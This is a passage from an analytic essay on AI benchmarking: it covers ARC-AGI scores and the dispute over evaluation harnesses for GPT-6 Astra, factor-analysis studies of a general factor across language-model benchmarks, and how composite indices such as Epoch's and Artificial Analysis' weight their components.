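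The score on the first version of ARC-AGI was the percentage of puzzles solved. It could indicate learning efficiency only if test-takers started with similar knowledge and practice, which is hard to check for an AI model whose developer doesn't disclose its training data.

Other critics doubt the definition or its link to the puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Good evidence now supports this warning, at least for the first version. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training it and generating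 its answers took about four hours on one chip. The model has practically no general ability, because it was trained only on coloured grids. On the second version, it solved about 17%.

### o3 at two budgets

General-purpose language models did badly on the first version for years, rising from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does send to companies' models:

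| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Text generated (tokens) | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Using about 172 times as much computing raised o3's score by 12 percentage points. A different amount would probably have given another score, so neither result is o3's "real" score. ARC Prize noted that a person will solve such a puzzle for about $5, and began requiring a cost figure with every score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

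OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much of the score came from it. By Chollet's definition, the extra practice makes the same score less impressive.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI". He noted that o3 still failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including many that are easy for people. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, however, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he considered it AGI, based on his own conversations with it. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the one tested on ARC-AGI, though both were called o3.

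### The second version

ARC Prize released the second version of ARC-AGI in March 2025. Its puzzles look like the old ones but combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds for each instead of 30. The best systems scored around 3–4% at launch. eWeek reported 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro and an average of 60% for a human panel.

That lead lasted about a year. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, at a cost of $2.20 per puzzle. It listed a system that Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, at $30 per puzzle. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting 95.0% for its newest model and 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

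Models had become better at reasoning, but ARC Prize suspects that they had also become familiar with ARC puzzles in training. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of digits, with no mention of ARC or of which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC colour code does, so ARC data must have been well represented in its training. The paper also describes how a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. ARC Prize doesn't claim to know whether anyone did this on purpose, but a high score doesn't show efficient learning if the puzzles are no longer new to the model.

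### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to find out what each control does and what counts as winning. This time the score includes a measure of efficiency. For each level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model that completes only four of five levels can get at most 67% for the game.

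The formula counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between moves or anything the model learned in training, so it covers only one part of Chollet's denominator. A model could get a perfect score because it learns quickly or because it has practised on thousands of similar games.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay on the benchmark, that humans "reliably score >90%". But OpenAI, working from the official game logs, estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

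When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every AI model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. In April, after ARC Prize had changed the human baseline and the cap, its paper ranked Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

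Anthropic produced Opus 5 in the months after the game format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It recognised common game mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

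### What happened on 3 September 2026

The argument over harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its engineers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work the game out again each time from a record of moves and its own brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which replaces older material with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated a sixth as much text.

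When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the semi-private games (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

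| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

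Changing the reasoning effort moves Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scores higher with no reasoning than with a little. To play these games, Astra mostly needs to retain what it has already worked out, but someone who had seen only the Standard scores might have concluded that it needs long reasoning.

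With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table put this figure beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, both from the official harness. A footnote said that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness, with two changed settings that didn't specifically target the benchmark. In the official harness Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize gave both of Astra's scores in the first line of its summary, but according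 to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including The Next Web itself, repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on launch day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Knoop said the evidence to call the model AGI was lacking.

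They also weren't using the term in the same way. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work. This is another example of the jingle fallacy, and even a perfect score under ARC Prize's definition wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI under OpenAI's. EconoTimes (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

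### What the scores belong to

OpenAI attributes the lower scores to poor elicitation. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they don't normally work in. The two settings contain no information about the games. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, 99.9% is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do. The adapter arguably also makes the comparison with people fairer, since human testers could remember their earlier reasoning.

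ARC Prize uses a common harness mainly because otherwise nobody can tell a better model from better software around it. It had seen Claude Opus 4.6 score 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, but 0% either way on another game. The high score on the first game owed a lot to human ingenuity that didn't carry over to the second. The Next Web mentions that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness by Nvidia, so 30.2% isn't that model's limit.

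Chollet conceded much to OpenAI in his July reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

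Even a common harness may handicap some models more than others. Astra gains 37 points from its own memory features, and another company's model might gain 5 or 60. Astra's 62.7% score allows a comparison with other models when all of them have to rely on their own notes, and its 99.9% score shows how well it plays such games for a developer who uses OpenAI's recommended settings. Finding out which company's model is best with its own recommended settings would require an adapter score for each model, which OpenAI's table doesn't provide.

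Both the lower and the higher score measure the model's trained weights together with a way of managing memory. The weights can't play a game by themselves, because software has to select what text they receive after each move. The Standard harness does this too, only more crudely. It is therefore a mistake to assign the lower score to the model and the higher one to the software, as The Next Web comes close to doing when it says that an assembled system scored 99.9% whereas the thing on sale is a model. The scores also don't describe the finished product, since ChatGPT adds instructions, tools and safety checks of its own, and OpenAI warns that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get.

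The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, began as an outside technique before OpenAI built the idea into o1. ARC Prize expects other good harness ideas to be built into models too. If compaction became a hidden part of every company's service, it would count as part of the model under the Standard harness, even if the weights had not changed.

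### Replacing a test once models pass it

ARC Prize has moved on to a new version each time models did well on the current one. This looks like moving the goalposts, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper partly supports that view. It describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, which it calls a moving target by definition.

In December 2024, before the second version was public, Chollet wrote that ARC was never meant as an acid test for AGI, and that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, no single version measures general intelligence. Each version is an attempt to find such tasks, and only a long failure to find any would count as evidence of AGI.

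This is a reasonable defence, and the timing supports it. Chollet said o3 wasn't AGI when he announced its record, and when ARC Prize launched the third version, it said that solving it would not prove AGI. There were also good reasons to retire the older puzzles besides models solving them. Low-cost entries to ARC Prize's own competition had together reached 81% on the first version by the end of 2024, and the colour code in Gemini's reasoning was a sign that the puzzles had leaked into training data. Physicists similarly improved their thermometers by finding out what was wrong with the old ones.

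A physicist can check a new thermometer against the old one over the range where both work, but ARC Prize looks for tasks that current models fail, so a low score at launch is partly a result of how it chose the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from over 90% on one version to 7.8% on the next is weak evidence about its overall intelligence. The third version also tests exploration and the choice of goals, which the grid puzzles didn't require. The 2019 definition of intelligence is broad enough to include both, but it would also have allowed many other tests.

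The counterexamples are also open to some doubt. Under Chollet's rule, failure at an easy task is evidence that a model lacks something, but Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. The harness therefore caused some of the gap that ARC Prize had measured, and it may also have made the March scores below 1% too low.

ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Most people can't do either on demand. A benchmark for these abilities might be valuable, but its tasks would no longer be easy for ordinary people. By Chollet's own rule, a model's failure on it therefore wouldn't show that the model falls short of AGI.

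## The general factor in AI benchmark results

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. This is the best evidence that a single number can describe an AI system. Spearman proposed general intelligence after observing the same pattern in schoolboys, and researchers have repeated his analysis with language models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. The general factor they find usually explains more of the variance in scores than the human one does. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that it explains 90% of the variance for language models, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

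### The factor studies

Ryan Burnell and colleagues did the first such study in 2023, using 29 language models and the HELM collection of benchmarks. The benchmarks correlated at 0.56 on average, according to Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so there could still be a general factor above the three, as with Thurstone's primary abilities. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, which is common with so few cases.

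Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. For the final version of their study, they took results in March 2024 for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many of these models were slight variations on one another, so counting them all would have been like testing the same person several times. They removed models that looked too similar until 591 remained. Looser similarity rules, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

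The models' scores on 12 tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac had expected the tests to form four groups taken from a theory of human intelligence (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge), but neither these groups nor a single factor fit the data well. They settled on a general factor behind all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

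Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were hardly separate tests. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, a common practice that tends to strengthen correlations between tests too. They acknowledge that their tests were narrow, with none for memory or spatial ability, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Benchmarks also have less measurement error because they are longer, but the average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than for people.

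In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found a dominant first component among 77 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | Exploratory factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
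| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | about 80% of all variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 65.6% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of all variance |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance in the scores while others exclude variance specific to a single test. Each percentage also depends on which models and tests the researchers included.

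### A rise and a fall

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, mostly from the developers' own reports. The models date from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and developers stop reporting scores on the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (science). The first component of these scores explained 90% of the variance. On a scale where the weakest of the 19 models gets 0 and the strongest 100, GPT-4 gets 58 and GPT-4o gets 86.

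Adding a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro, considerably lowers the first component's share of the variance, to about 62% in Krakauer's figures. Only nine models had all six scores. HumanEval and MMLU-Pro were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

Some of the 90% reflects only progress over time. Later models were better at everything, with scores rising by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. To remove this trend, Krakauer predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. The correlations were still all positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77%. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date therefore tends to be unusually good at programming too.

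Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

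In his interpretation, the general factor was strongest when every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and it weakened when companies specialised, especially when models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 began to reason at length before answering. He suggests that a second factor then appeared, which separates long reasoning from broad recall.

The last period has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. It is also too few to show that the first factor weakened. To see how large a first component can be by chance, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and repeated the analysis. With the third period's seven models, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty. It would do so more often with four models, so the last period's 64% doesn't establish that its models have a general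 factor.

The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more models, and in both periods the first component is larger than chance would explain. But it could have happened without any specialisation, because correlations shrink when the models being compared become more alike. Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is its general level plus a part specific to that benchmark, which typically varies by 7 points. If general levels typically vary by 20 points, two benchmarks will correlate at

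20²/(20² + 7²) = 0.89

and the first component of four such benchmarks will explain 92%. If general levels vary by only 12 points, the correlation is 0.75 and the share 81%, although each score is still produced in the same way. These numbers are invented, but something similar may have happened. Average scores on the five core benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, which left models less room to differ. When Krakauer instead analysed all 22 models together, adding them in order of release, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%.

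He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain in one ability at the expense of another. His evidence is that after he removed the first component from the five benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. But removing that component makes negative correlations almost unavoidable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −1/4.

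There is better evidence that the benchmarks form two groups. When only release date is controlled for, GSM8K correlates with HumanEval at 0.90 and MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K correlates with GPQA Diamond at only 0.47.

### What could produce the factor

Finding a general factor doesn't establish what causes it, as Thomson showed with his dice. Krakauer mentions two causes that have no close equivalent in human testing. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may be good and bad at the same things. Developers also try to improve their models' scores on the benchmarks that customers look at, and a company that works hard on mathematics questions probably works hard on programming questions too.

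Size is another candidate. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them usually do better. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters, and further gains were more gradual. They note that a larger model also needs more training data to benefit fully, so the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale.

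Whether the factor is an ability depends on which of these causes produces it. If larger models are better at every task, the ability is real and size explains it, just as practice explains why some people type faster. If developers have trained their models on leaked questions from all the popular benchmarks, the scores will also rise together, but the models may be no better at anything else, so the correlation alone can't show which cause is responsible.

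Ruan and colleagues made use of the connection with scale. Researchers already had scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data or the computing used to train it. Ruan and colleagues replaced these inputs with a few principal components of the model's benchmark scores, which they called its capabilities. As Kearns describes the method, the predicted score on a new task is

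score ≈ σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the capabilities, the other letters are constants fitted for that task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Within a family of related models, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the training computing. One family may gain more than another from the same amount.

Ruan and colleagues called these formulas observational scaling laws, because they can be fitted to published scores without training new models. They fitted the formulas to weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones on more complex tasks. The predictions were more accurate than those based on the amount of computing or the number of parameters alone.

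### Separating size from ability

Kearns suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken size for an ability. An ordinary factor model contains only test scores, unobserved factors and error. It has no place for size, so if larger models do better on every test, the model has to attribute the shared improvement to a factor. In the structured capabilities model, which Kearns proposed instead, size is a separate cause:

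capability = w × log(number of parameters) + a part not explained by size

test score = loadings × capabilities + error specific to the test

The first line comes from scaling laws and the second from psychology. Unlike principal component analysis, the statistical model allows for error in each test, so a badly worded set of questions doesn't necessarily distort the estimated capabilities.

Kearns fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The scores needed one more adjustment, because percentages are squeezed together near the top of the scale and near the level of guessing. If c is the score a model would get by guessing, the adjusted score is, apart from constants,

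log((score − c)/(1 − score))

On a task with two possible answers, where c is 0.5, going from 60% to 70% counts exactly as much as going from 95% to 98%.

The thesis compares versions of the analysis with and without these two changes:

| Version | Size included | Scores adjusted | Largest factors (share of shared variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Ordinary model, adjusted scores | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
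| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns presents the disappearance of the 72% factor as an advantage of the structured model and describes that factor as a stand-in for size. The middle row of the table doesn't support this explanation. Adjusting the scores was enough to split the large factor, and adding size then changed almost nothing. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the 72% factor. The new factors may still have a general factor above them, since the model allows them to correlate.

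A simpler calculation in the thesis shows more clearly how much model size contributes. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but not most of it. Removing the effect of training data as well might have reduced the factor further. Kearns also kept the near-copies of models that Ilić and Gignac had removed, and including families of similar models can make tasks look more closely related than they are.

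Nobody can tell from benchmark scores alone whether going from 60% to 70% is the same gain in ability as going from 70% to 80%. The answer affects whether these models appear to have one dominant factor or two of similar size. Early thermometer makers had the same difficulty in telling whether equal steps on their scales were equal changes in temperature.

### Rankings and scores

The order of the models is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because such an adjustment can't change which of two models did better on a task. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues showed that the order can also survive a change of test. They collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark in which AI systems identify what is in a photograph, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same.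 The old scores were therefore off by more than ten points as measures of ability, but people could still usually have used them to choose the better system.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a later experiment with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size and differ from it in every other respect. They trained the main system designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because the researchers trained each design again on the new images, the result doesn't show that a finished system keeps its rank when someone gives it unfamiliar pictures.

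The computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". But in the abstract of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he warns that researchers come to build models that exploit quirks in the data, and that the results are especially misleading in comparisons between people and machines. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His research group also considers it an open question why rankings remain reliable when researchers reuse the same benchmarks so heavily, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

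Rankings of language models are less consistent than those of image systems, partly because developers prepare their models for different tests. In *Train-before-Test* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same training for each benchmark's task before testing them, instead of trying to find out which models had already been prepared. In Gulliksen's terms, they coached every candidate equally. Rankings from the 24 benchmarks then agreed much more closely, and a single dimension captured nearly all the differences in scores.

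Model rankings agree more across benchmarks after the models receive the same further training. This is strong evidence for a general factor, since uneven preparation had been hiding some of the agreement instead of creating it. But these rankings reflect performance after further training, and the order may differ for models used exactly as the companies supply them. Independent researchers also can't retrain most of the leading commercial models in this way.

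Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough for a particular job. The best of 50 models may still make too many mistakes to prepare a tax return. Buyers most need rankings when comparing the best models, but rankings are least reliable there because the scores are close together.

### From many models to one

The general factor is useful for predicting how a model will do on a task it hasn't yet taken. Kearns tested this by leaving out one of the 19 tasks at a time, estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18, and using the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. The table gives the average squared error on the adjusted scale:

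| Prediction based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components (Ruan and colleagues' method) | 1.47 |
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |

The difference between the last two methods wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). But both did better than size alone on all 19 tasks, so the other scores carry information about a model that its size doesn't.

Predictions from the general factor apply to models like those in the sample and tasks like those in the battery. Placing Cognizant's small puzzle-solving model on the general factor by its ARC-AGI score would make it wrongly seem able to write and calculate well too. Benchmark scores correlate because developers of general-purpose models try to improve many abilities together. The correlations could weaken if more companies sold specialised models, even if no existing model changed.

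Correlations also don't measure the level of performance, so the general factor wouldn't show it if every model scored 40 points lower on a new test than on an old one. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore looked for abilities that standard benchmarks might miss. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility, and gave them to ten models. The results correlated with the models' standard benchmark scores but also showed weaknesses that those scores had missed.

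In the working-memory test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models received a record of all their earlier moves, so they didn't have to remember anything. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as an image and 0.99 when the same information was also written out. People did about equally well either way. On the easier image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A single score on the general factor can't show these differences between formats or between runs.

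The factor summarises differences between models. It doesn't identify anything that happens inside a model when it answers a question, so Borsboom and Molenaar's restriction on claims about people applies here as well. Two models could have the same factor score for different reasons, one because of its size and the other because of better training data. Kearns' statistical model includes size as a cause but can't establish that it is one. Researchers could learn more by intervening on a single AI model, for example by training it on mathematics and checking whether its programming improves. Unlike psychologists, they can start again from the same copy and change only one thing.

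Gignac had argued elsewhere, with Eva Szodorai, that intelligence means solving new problems, and that language models may show only "artificial achievement", because their training gives them so much practice at the kinds of problem the tests contain. Ilić and Gignac's published study leaves open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement and uses the neutral term "artificial general ability", although Krakauer describes them as having decided in favour of achievement. None of their 12 tests was a good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so their data couldn't have settled the question. A factor computed from exam questions would look much the same whether the best models reason better or have only had more training on similar questions.

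## Composite indices and the choice of weights

People who want one number for an AI model usually look up a composite index rather than compute a general factor. A composite index is a published number that combines several benchmarks by a stated rule. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to a large table of scores, the testing company Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine benchmarks, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues give equal weight to ten abilities. Each rule depends on assumptions about which abilities matter and whether a strength can make up for a weakness.

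### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give every AI model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on one scale, and predict scores with a formula similar to those of item response theory, a branch of educational testing:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

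As in Ruan and colleagues' formula, σ is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to hard.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predicted these scores best. A complete table would have 6,802 entries, so about four fifths were missing. The method can cope with this because a model that took two benchmarks connects the models that took only one of them. In this invented example, both slopes are 1:

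| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

If the easy test has difficulty 0, model A's capability is 1, since σ(1) is 73%, and model B's is 2. Model B scored 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3, one unit above B's capability. Model C scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 4. A and C have no test in common, but the formula places C three units ahead of A and predicts that A would score 12% on the hard test.

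C's value depends on B's answers. If B had seen some of the hard questions in training and scored 50%, the hard test's difficulty would come out as 2 and C's capability as 3, even though C's own answers were the same. In the real table, many models connect the benchmarks, so one misleading score distorts the values less. But every value can still shift a little when Epoch AI adds results and refits the formula, which it does periodically, according to its *Methodology*.

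The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one benchmark, a set of common-sense language puzzles called WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The zero is as arbitrary as that of the Celsius scale, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 66% more capable.

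Comparisons between differences in score do not depend on the scale's zero or unit, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 however the scale is set. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring differences in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", though they doubt that people understand a jump precisely enough to say what a model two jumps ahead could do. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

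Ho and colleagues also concede that a single number can't really capture what a model can do. They assumed that it could because they wanted to try the simplest method first, and they checked where its predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. (Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of the researchers are employed there.)

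Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in November 2025, when he ran a principal component analysis on benchmark scores. He found a large general component and a second, smaller one that he called "Claudiness". It was high for models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's models tended to be.

This second dimension matters for the index because the mix of benchmarks implicitly weights different skills, even though nobody at Epoch AI decides that coding should count for 20%. If Epoch AI added ten more coding benchmarks, Claude models would probably rise relative to Gemini models.

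### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and runs the tests itself, while many of the scores in Epoch AI's table come from outside groups that use different harnesses. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* calls the index "the independent scorecard both companies cite", meaning Anthropic and Google.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored the new model 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index on 3 September. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 53 on version 4.3 a few days later.

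| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

In between, Artificial Analysis had removed GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated, and replaced two other tests with harder or broader ones. It had also added AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long documents. GDP.pdf had 10% of the weight, and Astra's result of 33.2%, the best of any model, added 3.3 of a possible 10 points to its score.

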